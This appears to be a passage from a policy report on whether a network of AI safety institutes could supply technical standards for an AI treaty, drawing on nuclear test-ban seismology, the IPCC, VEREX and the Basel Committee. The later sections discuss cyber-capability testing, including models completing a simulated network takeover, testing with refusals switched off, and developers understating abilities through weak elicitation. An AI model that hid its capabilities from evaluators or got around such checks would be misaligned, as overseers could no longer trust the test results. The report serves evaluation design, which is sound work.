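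US CAISI also compared what the models cost to use and counted how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party positions that it considered inaccurate or misleading. Neither measure would belong in a treaty on dangerous capabilities. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as evidence that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Later in 2025, US CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

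The jailbreaking gap is too large to ignore, even though the government that reported it has a commercial interest and Lutnick drew a convenient conclusion from it. But the American institute chose the models, tests and comparisons by itself. If it later proposed one of those tests for a treaty, Chinese officials would remember how Washington had used the earlier results.

Since then the American government has gone from criticising Chinese models to banning some of them from its own systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites a US notice of 27 October 2026 about an order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies. The order cited supply-chain, data-security and other risks, so it may not have depended on US CAISI's scores. A Chinese company would still have good reason to fear losing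 customers because of a bad result in an international test.

China has responded to the wider American campaign more than to any particular test. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that on 1 December 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson said American limits on chips and on remote access to computing power were meant to suppress China's AI development. The spokesperson also said the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups "without any factual basis" over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry did not challenge US CAISI's measurements in these remarks, but disputes like these make it harder for officials to treat measurement as neutral.

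### Could a few countries begin and China join later?

The strongest counterargument is that treaties rarely begin with every country that eventually joins. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The Indian Express article recommends a similar approach for AI, in which middle powers build an "architecture" that both the United States and China can join later. Beijing and Washington could take years to agree on a first draft, and the network could use that time to find faults in its tests.

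History gives some support to both sides of this argument. The Council of Europe wrote its 2001 convention on cybercrime with help from the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, then opened it to other countries. China never joined. It complained that it had not taken part in the drafting, and later supported a separate UN convention on cybercrime, which it signed in October 2025. The 2001 convention dealt mostly with police cooperation, in which China might have been expected to see some advantage.

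Missile exports are a more encouraging case. In 1987 the G7 countries agreed on voluntary export controls, known as the Missile Technology Control Regime, with a technical annex listing the equipment they covered. China did not help write the regime's rules and is still not a member. But in 1992 it promised to follow the main guidelines, and in 2002 it issued its own control list, which closely resembled the annex. Good technical drafting was only part of the reason China did this, because the United States had also used sanctions to press for it.

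China is more likely to copy a technical list into its own law than to submit to an institution it did not help design. It might therefore adopt the methods in an annex on AI testing if it could do so without endorsing the network. Verification would be harder, because other countries would want to know whether Chinese testers had applied the methods properly.

The UN's work on state behaviour in cyberspace shows the value of involving rivals earlier. According to the Indian Express article, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, eleven years after the first such group met. The next group deadlocked in 2017, and the General Assembly then set up two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. The norms survived the split partly because the main rivals had already accepted them. However,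 AI developers will not wait eleven years for a definition.

### Scientists already meet

Chinese and Western researchers have produced joint texts on AI safety without a treaty and without China being in the network. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including Chinese academics and staff of the leading American developers. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides the field into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after deployment. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among the organisers, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

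A smaller series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has been more specific about dangerous abilities. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines that would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. These red lines are closer to what treaty negotiators would need than a research agenda is, though the scientists did not attach a test to each one.

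Scientists can agree on such texts more easily than governments can because the texts bind nobody. Participants also choose to attend, so they are probably more worried about AI and more willing to cooperate than the average official in either country. Still, the meetings have practical value because Chinese AI experts who already know their Western colleagues could start comparing methods quickly if officials allowed it. Soviet and Western scientists similarly discussed how to detect nuclear tests before their governments agreed on a ban.

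Singapore is an obvious place to try this. It belongs to the network, has helped lead all three joint testing exercises and organised the 2025 meeting with Chinese participants. It could invite Chinese researchers to examine a test protocol without asking the other nine members to admit the Chinese government. The US government might object if the protocol covered weapons or used unpublished American work, but a first trial wouldn't need to do either.

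### Four ways to involve China

The options differ mainly in how much political agreement they require. Adan and colleagues favoured tiered membership, with associate status for governments and observer status for particular institutions or people. The table also lists two arrangements that would leave China outside the network.

| Option | What it would require | What China could do |
|---|---|---|
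| Full membership | Agreement among the ten members, including the United States, and a body authorised to represent China | Help choose projects, lead tests and write shared guidance |
| Associate or observer status | Rules for a second tier, and a decision on which Chinese bodies may attend which meetings | Join selected working groups without a vote |
| Parallel testing | A public protocol, a model both sides can run, safe test questions and an exchange of logs | Repeat the network's measurements and propose changes |
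| A US–China channel | Agreement between two governments and officials assigned to the work | Exchange warnings and testing practices directly with Washington |

Full membership would give China the most influence over the text, but it is the option least likely to succeed. The members tend to work by consensus, so the United States could probably block an application. China might not apply to join a group that British and American officials had organised for two years. If China did join, the other members would have to decide what to withhold from a rival, and they might move their most useful work into smaller meetings.

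Observer status is more realistic. Adan and colleagues suggest project groups with a fixed end date, so that a failed collaboration would do little lasting damage. The network could invite the Shanghai AI Lab to a group on test reporting, for instance, and leave biological weapons risks to institutes that already share classified information. CAICT has closer ties to the government, so inviting it would be more sensitive but would also give the network better access to Chinese officials.

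Observers can only comment on other people's work. That may be acceptable for voluntary guidance, but a government that expects to be bound by the rules will want more than a chance to comment. Inviting one Chinese laboratory would also not answer the complaint about exclusive circles if members still made every decision without it.

Parallel testing seems the most promising option, because neither side would have to recognise the other's institution as an equal. Each could download the same open-weight models, follow the same protocol on its own computers and publish the scores. Half the models could be American and half Chinese, so that neither government could claim that only its companies were being tested. If the results differed, the teams could compare logs.

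They should start with a harmless subject, such as maths or finding faults in ordinary software. A trial would be cheap and would show negotiators whether the testers could trust one another's logs. Success would not prove that the two countries could jointly measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, where they would have to protect the questions and perhaps the models. But if two teams could not agree on a maths score, nothing in a treaty should depend on a more complicated one.

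### What the US–China talks have produced

The United States and China have begun a separate AI dialogue in which the network has no role. They held the first round in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led that round. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

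The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An investor quoted in the Straits Times article, Stephen Wu, raised more important questions: whether the text defines an "incident", and who is at each end of the channel. A stolen model and an AI-assisted intrusion might need different people to respond.

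On 10 November, Bessent gave the dialogue a more technical purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is almost exactly what the network works on, so US CAISI could discuss test methods with Chinese experts under the Treasury's direction before the network has formally invited anyone from China.

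Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

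Most of the evidence for the military agreement comes from Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side included it in a written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

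Trump's own position was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants each country to regulate AI on its own, which would leave room for shared test methods but very little for a treaty.

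The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). No public account of it had appeared by the start of December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move them from exchanging practices towards setting obligations, a step the American government has so far resisted.

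There are reasons to doubt the dialogue will go that far. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. The United States is also trying to cooperate and compete with China through the same department, the Treasury. Mint reports that the Treasury helped write the new limits on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. It also imposed the sanctions on Chinese start-ups. Bessent may have the authority to trade one issue against another, but Chinese testers could worry that anything they disclosed would help him tighten the restrictions.

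A two-country channel would also exclude the network's other members. If the United States and China agreed on a test method by themselves, Kenya or Canada might have as much reason to resent it as China would to resent a text from the network. The two governments could reduce this problem by publishing the method and letting other institutes try it. They might begin by defining an incident. The channel needs a definition anyway, and Adan and colleagues list such definitions among the information that institutes can share at very low risk.

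## What have expert bodies done in earlier treaty negotiations?

Rival governments have let their scientists work together before. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War spent twenty years designing a system to detect nuclear tests. Other expert bodies assessed climate change, studied how to verify the ban on biological weapons, and wrote capital rules for banks. Some of the technical texts these four bodies wrote for governments became law, but others had little effect.

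### The seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Experts from both blocs first met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The hardest part was telling underground explosions from earthquakes. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, but even these would have left some events unexplained, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives Soviet estimates of about 20 such events a year and American estimates of about 100. The experts tended to read the same data in ways that suited their own governments, and nobody built the posts.

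Occasional expert meetings continued until 1973, when two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided after the last one that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes the proposal as an attempt at partial progress while the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed over whether a ban could be verified. On 22 July 1976, the Geneva disarmament conference, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts.

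The conference gave the group a narrow mandate to specify the characteristics and costs of an international monitoring system, made up of seismic stations, a way to send their data, and centres to analyse it. The conference did not ask the group whether states should ban tests. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) adds that the conference limited the group to seismology "for political reasons", although radioactive gases and underwater sound can also reveal an explosion.

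Most of the members were seismologists, and they came from countries that distrusted one another. The United States, India and Japan attended the first session in August 1976. The Soviet Union missed it but sent experts within a year, and a Chinese expert was taking part by 1986. The Conference on Disarmament recorded Soviet, American, Iranian and Pakistani experts at the August 1991 session.

By 1978 the group had agreed on a basic design, with more than 50 stations, an international data exchange and several data centres. At the time, analysts at each station read a signal's arrival time and strength from the recording by eye and sent the figures by telex over the weather services' lines. The group planned to exchange full recordings only on request.

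The members then tested the design three times on a global scale. The first test, in 1984, used 75 stations in 37 countries, which reported to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The second, in 1991, added a centre in Canberra, direct links between the centres' computers and some digital data. Afterwards the group settled on a single centre, with primary stations that sent data continuously and auxiliary stations that sent it on request. The third test began in January 1995 with a centre near Washington. That centre ran until early 2000, when the treaty's own organisation in Vienna was taking over.

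Much of this design went into the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), which contains the group's results from the third test, compares the test network with the one in the draft treaty. Of the 50 primary stations planned for the treaty, 32 were already working in the test. The group had expected most or all of the test's 90 auxiliary stations to join the treaty's network, but only 38 did. Too many of the 90 were in North America, Europe and Australia, because those stations were available. The experts designing the treaty's system dropped many of them and spread the network more evenly.

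The AI network could easily make the same mistake. Its members have designed their joint tests around the software, languages and computing power they had, which is sensible for a trial. But a treaty open to most countries would need to cover places and languages that the members left out.

Several of the people who praise the group also belonged to it. Dahlman chaired it from 1983, Console was a member from the start, and Ringdal (1996), who gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, was its scientific secretary. But the number of stations that passed from the test to the treaty supports their view. Johnson (2009), a disarmament campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, agrees in her history of them, *Unfinished Business*, that the treaty benefited from the group's years of preparation.

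### How scientists and diplomats divided the test-ban talks

The group had worked for almost eighteen years before the negotiations opened in January 1994. The negotiating mandate, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), required the diplomats to "take into account" the group's work, along with all existing and future proposals. They had to consider the group's design but could have rejected it.

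Scientists also took part in the talks themselves. Peter Marshall, a British government seismologist who had belonged to the group since 1976, led the work on the monitoring system. He and other experts had to plan networks for the three technologies the group had not been allowed to study: detectors for radioactive particles and gases, for underwater sound, and for very low-frequency sound in the air. In 1995 the committee gave an Australian delegate, Patrick Cole, the separate job of getting states to agree on treaty language for the options the scientists produced.

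Marshall's team offered six options, each designed around the smallest explosion the system should reliably detect. Four assumed a yield of one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of conventional explosive. The others assumed five kilotons or a tenth of a kiloton. The delegations chose one kiloton, mainly to keep costs down. Some feared that the nuclear powers would then feel free to test anything smaller, so Marshall explained that the figure was a design target and did not permit any explosion.

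AI negotiators would also need to distinguish the level at which a test can reliably detect an ability from the capability threshold at which a developer has to stop, since the two may differ. If they set the threshold at the test's detection limit, they might permit dangerous abilities because those abilities were hard to measure.

Johnson thinks Marshall calmed the disputes by being open about the political consequences of each technical option. This also helped delegations with few experts of their own. The example suggests that technical advisers shouldn't avoid politics altogether, since delegates can't choose sensibly between two designs without knowing whom each would favour.

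Diplomats and their governments kept control of the main decisions, including what the treaty would ban. For much of the talks, the nuclear powers wanted to keep conducting very small tests but disagreed about the size limit. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States wanted to allow explosions equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, while France reportedly wanted 100 to 300 tons. In August 1995, after an outcry over France's decision to resume testing in the Pacific, both countries accepted a ban on explosions of any size. Until 1996, China held out for a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

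States also decided who could order an inspection. China wanted inspections to be hard to order, and in August 1996 the United States accepted that at least 30 members of the treaty's executive council would have to vote for one. Seismologists could tell the council where an explosion had probably happened, but the number of votes required depended on how much each government feared that others would cheat and how much it feared having foreign inspectors on its own territory.

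Politics affected the technical work too. In January 1996, when the network seemed almost complete, Russia demanded extra stations near the other nuclear powers' test sites, and China objected. The United States brokered a deal that moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. Delegations also argued over what the data centre should do. The United States wanted it to list events and leave the interpretation to governments, while developing countries with few analysts wanted more help. Under the final treaty, the centre screens out events that appear natural, and governments judge the rest. An AI treaty would raise the same problem, because somebody would have to decide whether a model's score means it is dangerous.

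This preparation did not stop India from using the Conference on Disarmament's consensus rule to veto the text in August 1996. India refused to join a treaty that set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, but the treaty would enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

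The treaty has still not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, partly over verification, even though, in Johnson's view, American negotiators had obtained everything essential they wanted on verification. States built the monitoring system anyway. The system was only about 60% complete when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. By June 2023, the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, had installed 300 of the 321 planned stations (CTBTO, 2023).

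Dahlman writes that nobody saw the group's work as a substitute for negotiations or a promise to start them. He thinks its formal link to the Conference on Disarmament encouraged states to send experts and pay for stations. Stable leadership also helped, since the group had only two chairs in twenty years. Some diplomats now want a similar group for nuclear disarmament. *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a paper from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, says this group would study problems that may arise in future talks without designing a specific system, but questions remain about its membership, location and funding.

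### The climate panel that did not get the negotiation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began with a broader mandate. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created it in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. They asked it to assess the science, the likely effects and the possible responses. Its members are governments, and any UN country can join. For the first assessment, a British scientist chaired the group on climate science, a Soviet scientist led the group on effects, and an American official led the group on responses.

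The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has scientists review published research and government delegates approve the summary line by line. It does no experiments of its own. Its first assessment, finished by August 1990, included a list of possible elements for a climate convention, so the panel had come closer to drafting a treaty than the AI network has.

Even so, the General Assembly gave the job to a new negotiating committee in December 1990. Some Western governments preferred talks under the panel's two parent bodies, with the scientists close at hand. Many developing countries wanted the Assembly in charge, because they had equal standing there and could make sure the talks covered money and development as well as emissions. They also had too few experts to play a full part in the panel and saw it as dominated by rich countries.

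The climate panel was open to every government and included the main rivals of the time, but states still preferred to negotiate through a separate committee. The network, with ten members, would have a much weaker claim to negotiate a treaty.

The panel still played an important role. It updated its assessment for the negotiators in 1992 and later wrote methods for estimating each country's greenhouse gas emissions. The experts could not impose these methods by themselves. But under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, once the panel had accepted the methods and the parties had agreed on them, states with binding targets had to use them to measure whether they had met those targets.

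This arrangement would suit the network better than taking part in the negotiations. But the panel had a large advantage over the network, because its members could check one another's emissions estimates against fuel sales and other economic records, whereas an AI model's developer holds much of the evidence about its abilities.

### Verifying the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but contains no system for verifying the ban. In September 1991 the parties to the convention created a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to look for one. The group was open to every party. A diplomat, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, chaired it, so the experts did not run it alone.

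The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) reproduces the group's mandate to identify and examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group had to assess whether each measure could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets. The experts met for four two-week sessions between March 1992 and September 1993.

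The experts identified 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring scientific publications. Others meant going to a site to interview staff, take samples or examine people medically. A participant described each measure, and the whole group then discussed its strengths and weaknesses until everyone accepted the text. They also examined five combinations of measures, since a government's declarations, for instance, are more useful if inspectors can check them.

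The experts' main difficulty was that a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same microbes and much of the same equipment. They concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was breaking the convention, but that some combinations might do better. They also found it hard to agree on lists of dangerous agents and quantities, which many of the measures would depend on. They said that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention, but did not propose a complete system because that was outside their mandate.

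The practical testing was limited. Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain inspected a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments reported that the visits had not exposed commercial secrets. But two visits, described by the governments that organised them, were unlikely to reassure all drug companies, and the group agreed that protecting commercial information needed more work.

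The parties held a special conference in September 1994 to consider the report and created a new group, again chaired by Tóth, to negotiate a binding protocol. In March 2001 he circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no verification system.

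The experts had already described both problems in 1993. Their agreed wording let every government accept the report while drawing its own conclusions about how serious the problems were. That was probably necessary for consensus, but it left the hardest judgements to the negotiators. The network's members did something similar when they published a range of reading-test scores without deciding which prompting method was right.

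The biological experts don't deserve the blame for what happened in 2001, because the new American administration was sceptical of several arms control agreements and might have rejected a better-tested system too. But they had held eight weeks of meetings and two trial inspections, whereas the seismologists had completed two global tests when negotiations began and had a third under way before their treaty was finished. More trials might not have persuaded the administration, but they would have made it easier to tell whether its technical objections were right.

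### Bank supervisors who needed no treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision shows what a technical body can do without a treaty. Central-bank governors from a group of rich countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets abroad. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, and the Bank for International Settlements in Basel provides its secretariat. The committee has no founding treaty, and its decisions have no legal force.

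In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published a standard for how much capital international banks should hold to absorb losses. The minimum was 8% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Members agreed to apply it by the end of 1992, each through its own law. The European Community passed directives, for example, while American regulators issued rules. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the standard.

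Foreign ministries had little to do with this, but politics still mattered. American and British supervisors had agreed on a common approach in January 1987 and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. This gave Japan, whose banks held less capital, a good reason to join a wider agreement. Later, banks in other countries wanted to meet the standard because investors and foreign supervisors expected them to.

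China based its 2004 capital rules largely on the committee's standards, although it did not join the committee until 2009. This suggests that China will sometimes copy a technical text it did not write. But in banking it had a commercial reason to do so, because Chinese banks wanted to attract foreign investors and expand abroad.

The supervisors also had a measurement problem that resembles the network's. In 2004 the committee's standards began to let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk that borrowers would not repay. In 2013 the committee published a comparison in which 32 banks assessed many of the same borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points from a benchmark of 10%. Some of the variation came from differences in the banks' methods rather than in the risks themselves. In 2017 the committee restricted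 the use of these models and limited how far they could reduce a bank's capital requirement.

That decision went further than anything the network has done. The bank supervisors narrowed the choice of method after several years of argument, even though some large banks would have to hold more capital as a result. The institutes, by contrast, left the choice of prompting method open.

Members can delay adopting a voluntary standard. American regulators did not propose rules for the 2017 changes until 2023, and opposition from banks then held them up. The committee's earlier standards also did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. A voluntary standard might work for reporting AI test results, where a country that adopts it late does limited harm. It would be much riskier as the only limit on models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

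### How close is the network to these bodies?

The table compares the four bodies with the network. "Rivals" means the countries whose agreement mattered most and was hardest to get.

| Body | Rivals as members | Mandate | Joint tests | Link to a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | The United States and the Soviet Union, later China | From the Geneva disarmament conference, to specify a monitoring system | Three global tests, 1984 to 2000 | Reported to the conference that later negotiated the treaty |
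| Climate panel | Yes, open to all UN members | From two UN bodies, to assess science, effects and responses | None | A separate committee negotiated, and parties later adopted the panel's methods |
| VEREX | Yes, open to all parties to the convention | From the parties, to examine possible verification measures | Two trial inspections by three countries | Its report led to protocol talks, which failed in 2001 |
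| Basel Committee | Commercial rivals from the start, China from 2009 | From central-bank governors, to improve bank supervision | Trial calculations and comparisons with banks, mostly since 2001 | None; members put its standards into national law |
| The network | China has never been a member | A statement by leaders and a mission statement the members wrote themselves | Three exercises, October 2024 to July 2025 | None |

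The network most resembles the Group of Scientific Experts. In both, government specialists ran the same procedure in several countries, compared the results and improved the method. The network started faster, finishing a pilot before its first meeting, while the Group's seismologists took eight years to reach their first global test. But the network's exercises lasted only about nine months in total, the main rival is not a member, and there is no negotiating forum for the network to report to.

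The network's legal form is closer to the Basel Committee's. Both work by consensus without a founding treaty, and their texts take effect only if members use them at home. But the bank supervisors on the Basel Committee can order a bank to raise capital and, in the worst case, help to close it. Among the network's members, only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers over developers. Most of the institutes would have to ask a minister or parliament to enforce any standard they agreed on.

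The network's subject matter is uncomfortably close to that of VEREX. An AI model that helps a researcher design a vaccine may help someone else design a weapon, just as one factory could make either. In both cases, inspectors also need access to private premises and commercial secrets. The network has one advantage, since its members can repeat a test on a model more often than inspectors could realistically visit the same factory.

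In three of the four cases, a political body decided whether to negotiate and other people did the bargaining. The bank supervisors are the exception, because they already had authority over the firms and did not need a treaty. No comparable group of technical experts led negotiations for a major security treaty in these cases, and the network is weaker than most of those groups in membership or mandate. The experts still had influence when they supplied something negotiators could not produce themselves, such as a tested design or a method for counting emissions.

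### Where the comparisons break down

The seismologists could spend decades improving their instruments because an underground explosion sends out much the same waves now as it did in 1976. Their basic design of 1978 was still useful in 1996. AI developers, by contrast, release more capable models several times a year, and the network's first maths test was probably out of date when the members ran it. The network can still share data and repeat trials as the seismologists did, but it should expect to replace its tests much more often.

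Even the seismic system has become dated. Dahlman notes that scientists have since built many new stations for their own research, and that in a given area these can detect far more than the treaty's stations alone. He warns that systems fixed by a treaty may become obsolete. During the negotiations, Russia proposed starting with a basic system and adding new methods over time, which would have partly addressed this problem. Johnson reports that the United States, Britain and France opposed the proposal because they saw it as a commitment to open-ended verification. An AI treaty would need a very similar arrangement, and the same governments might again object to committing to tests that haven't been written yet.

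Dangerous AI models are also harder to detect from a distance than explosions. Seismic waves cross borders, so other countries can detect an explosion without the permission of the country that caused it. An AI model running on a company's own computers gives off no such signal. Outsiders could learn that a company had built a very large data centre, but not whether its newest model could plan a cyberattack. To find that out, they would need access to the model or would have to trust somebody who had it.

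The seismologists had to worry about deception. A state might try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern, which was one reason most of the experts also wanted detectors for radioactive gases. An AI developer could similarly make a model look weaker by putting little effort into eliciting its capabilities. Using several kinds of test would help, as it did with explosions, but the evaluators would have to assume that the company had given them the model it actually used.

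Private ownership may matter even more. Governments carried out nuclear tests themselves, so they could stop by giving an order. Companies build most of the leading AI models, and a government that signed a treaty would have to make them obey it. The test-ban precedent offers little help with this problem. Drug companies' wish to protect their secrets contributed to the failure of the biological weapons protocol. Banks accepted international standards because they needed licences and the trust of investors, but most countries do not require a licence to train an AI model.

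Companies also employ many of the people who best understand how to test advanced AI. The seismologists worked mostly for governments and universities, and could design a monitoring system without asking for anyone's trade secrets. If the network kept company experts out, it would miss important knowledge about the newest models, but if it relied on them, they could shape the rules for their employers' products. Critics made a similar complaint when the Basel Committee let large banks use their own risk models.

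## What would a technical annex written by the network contain?

An AI annex would have to be as specific as the seismologists' plan for the test ban, which set out how many stations were needed and how they would send their data. For example, a treaty might require each party to report any model that crossed a capability threshold for cyberattacks and to pause its deployment. The articles would state this duty, and the annex would have to specify how officials in each country could determine whether a model had crossed the threshold.

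UK AISI has already built a test that might suit, called The Last Ones. It is a simulated company network in which an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, became the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

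### The annex in outline

The wording in this table is illustrative. The last column separates what experts could settle with evidence from what governments would have to decide.

| Entry | Possible wording | Scientific or political? |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | One identified version of the model, with its refusals switched off and common hacking tools available | Both: governments decide whether safeguards count |
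| Tasks | Full takeover of three simulated company networks, one with active defenders | Scientific, once governments have named the danger |
| Elicitation | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt, with prompts tuned on practice networks | Both: the budget depends on which attackers governments fear |
| Number of runs | 200 on each network, fixed in advance | Scientific, once governments have accepted an error rate |
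| Scoring | An attempt succeeds only if the agent takes over the whole network by permitted means | Both |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for the success rate on each network | Scientific |
| Threshold | Success in half of all attempts on at least two networks | Political |
| Benefit of the doubt | Report the model if it may be above the threshold, and pause it if it clearly is | Political |
| Who tests | The institute of the developer's country and one foreign institute | Political |
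| Disclosure | Scores for the public, logs for the institutes, details of the attacks for the developer | Both |

The network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), covers only part of what this annex would need. It excludes tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results.

### Which model, and how much effort?

Drafters would have to specify a checkpoint, meaning the model as saved at one point in its training, because versions of the same model can differ in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that people had disagreed about Mythos Preview's abilities partly because there were two versions of it. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the April version was much stronger. The annex could identify the checkpoint by a digital fingerprint of the file. Drafters would also have to decide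 how much further training a developer could do before the model needed a new test.

The annex would also need a rule about which models to test, and the rule would have to cover more than models trained to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. Any strong general model might therefore cross the threshold, even if its developer had no interest in cyberattacks.

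Most public models refuse to help with an obvious attack, so a test of the public version partly measures its safeguards. Evaluators can sometimes get around this, as when the research non-profit METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing without safeguards makes sense if governments worry that models will be stolen or jailbroken. But a company that had spent heavily on safeguards would object to a pause imposed without considering them, and experts could not settle that disagreement by testing.

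The word "deployment" would cause similar trouble. Anthropic gave the April version of Mythos Preview to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. A party could argue that such limited access is not deployment, or that a company's internal use of a model is not. If the annex allowed either argument, a developer could keep using a model that had crossed the threshold.

Elicitation needs the most careful drafting, because the amount of computing a model may use during a test can change its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including UK AISI's hacking tasks. Each model could process 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. On most of the benchmarks outside cybersecurity, this was ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. When a model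 ran short of working memory, software replaced the earlier part of its work with a summary so that it could continue.

With a larger allowance, scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, advanced maths and on several other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher with a large allowance, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed allowance could therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. The network's own exercise on agents had found almost no benefit from a larger allowance, but the testers had only doubled it.

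Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects that it would have done better with more. The test therefore shows what the model can do with that many tokens, and nobody knows what it could do with ten times as many. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of token limits, and point out that high limits are informative about well-resourced attackers and low limits about those with less money. Scientists can measure how scores change with the limit, but governments would have to choose the limit at which the duty applies. For example, 5 million tokens might be enough for a treaty about petty criminals, but not for one about hostile states.

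The institutes would also have to agree on how much effort evaluators should put into prompts. NAAIMES recommends scoring all models the same way, but allows that evaluators may need different prompts to get the best from each. UK AISI gives its staff a checklist that includes fixing serious failures and making proper use of outside tools, but it treats the more creative parts of the work as "evolving norms". That is reasonable inside one institute, but a state cannot easily prove that it has followed a norm that is still evolving. Drafters could instead specify a minimum effort, such as two specialists working for two weeks on practice networks, and require a log of every change.

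### How many attempts are enough?

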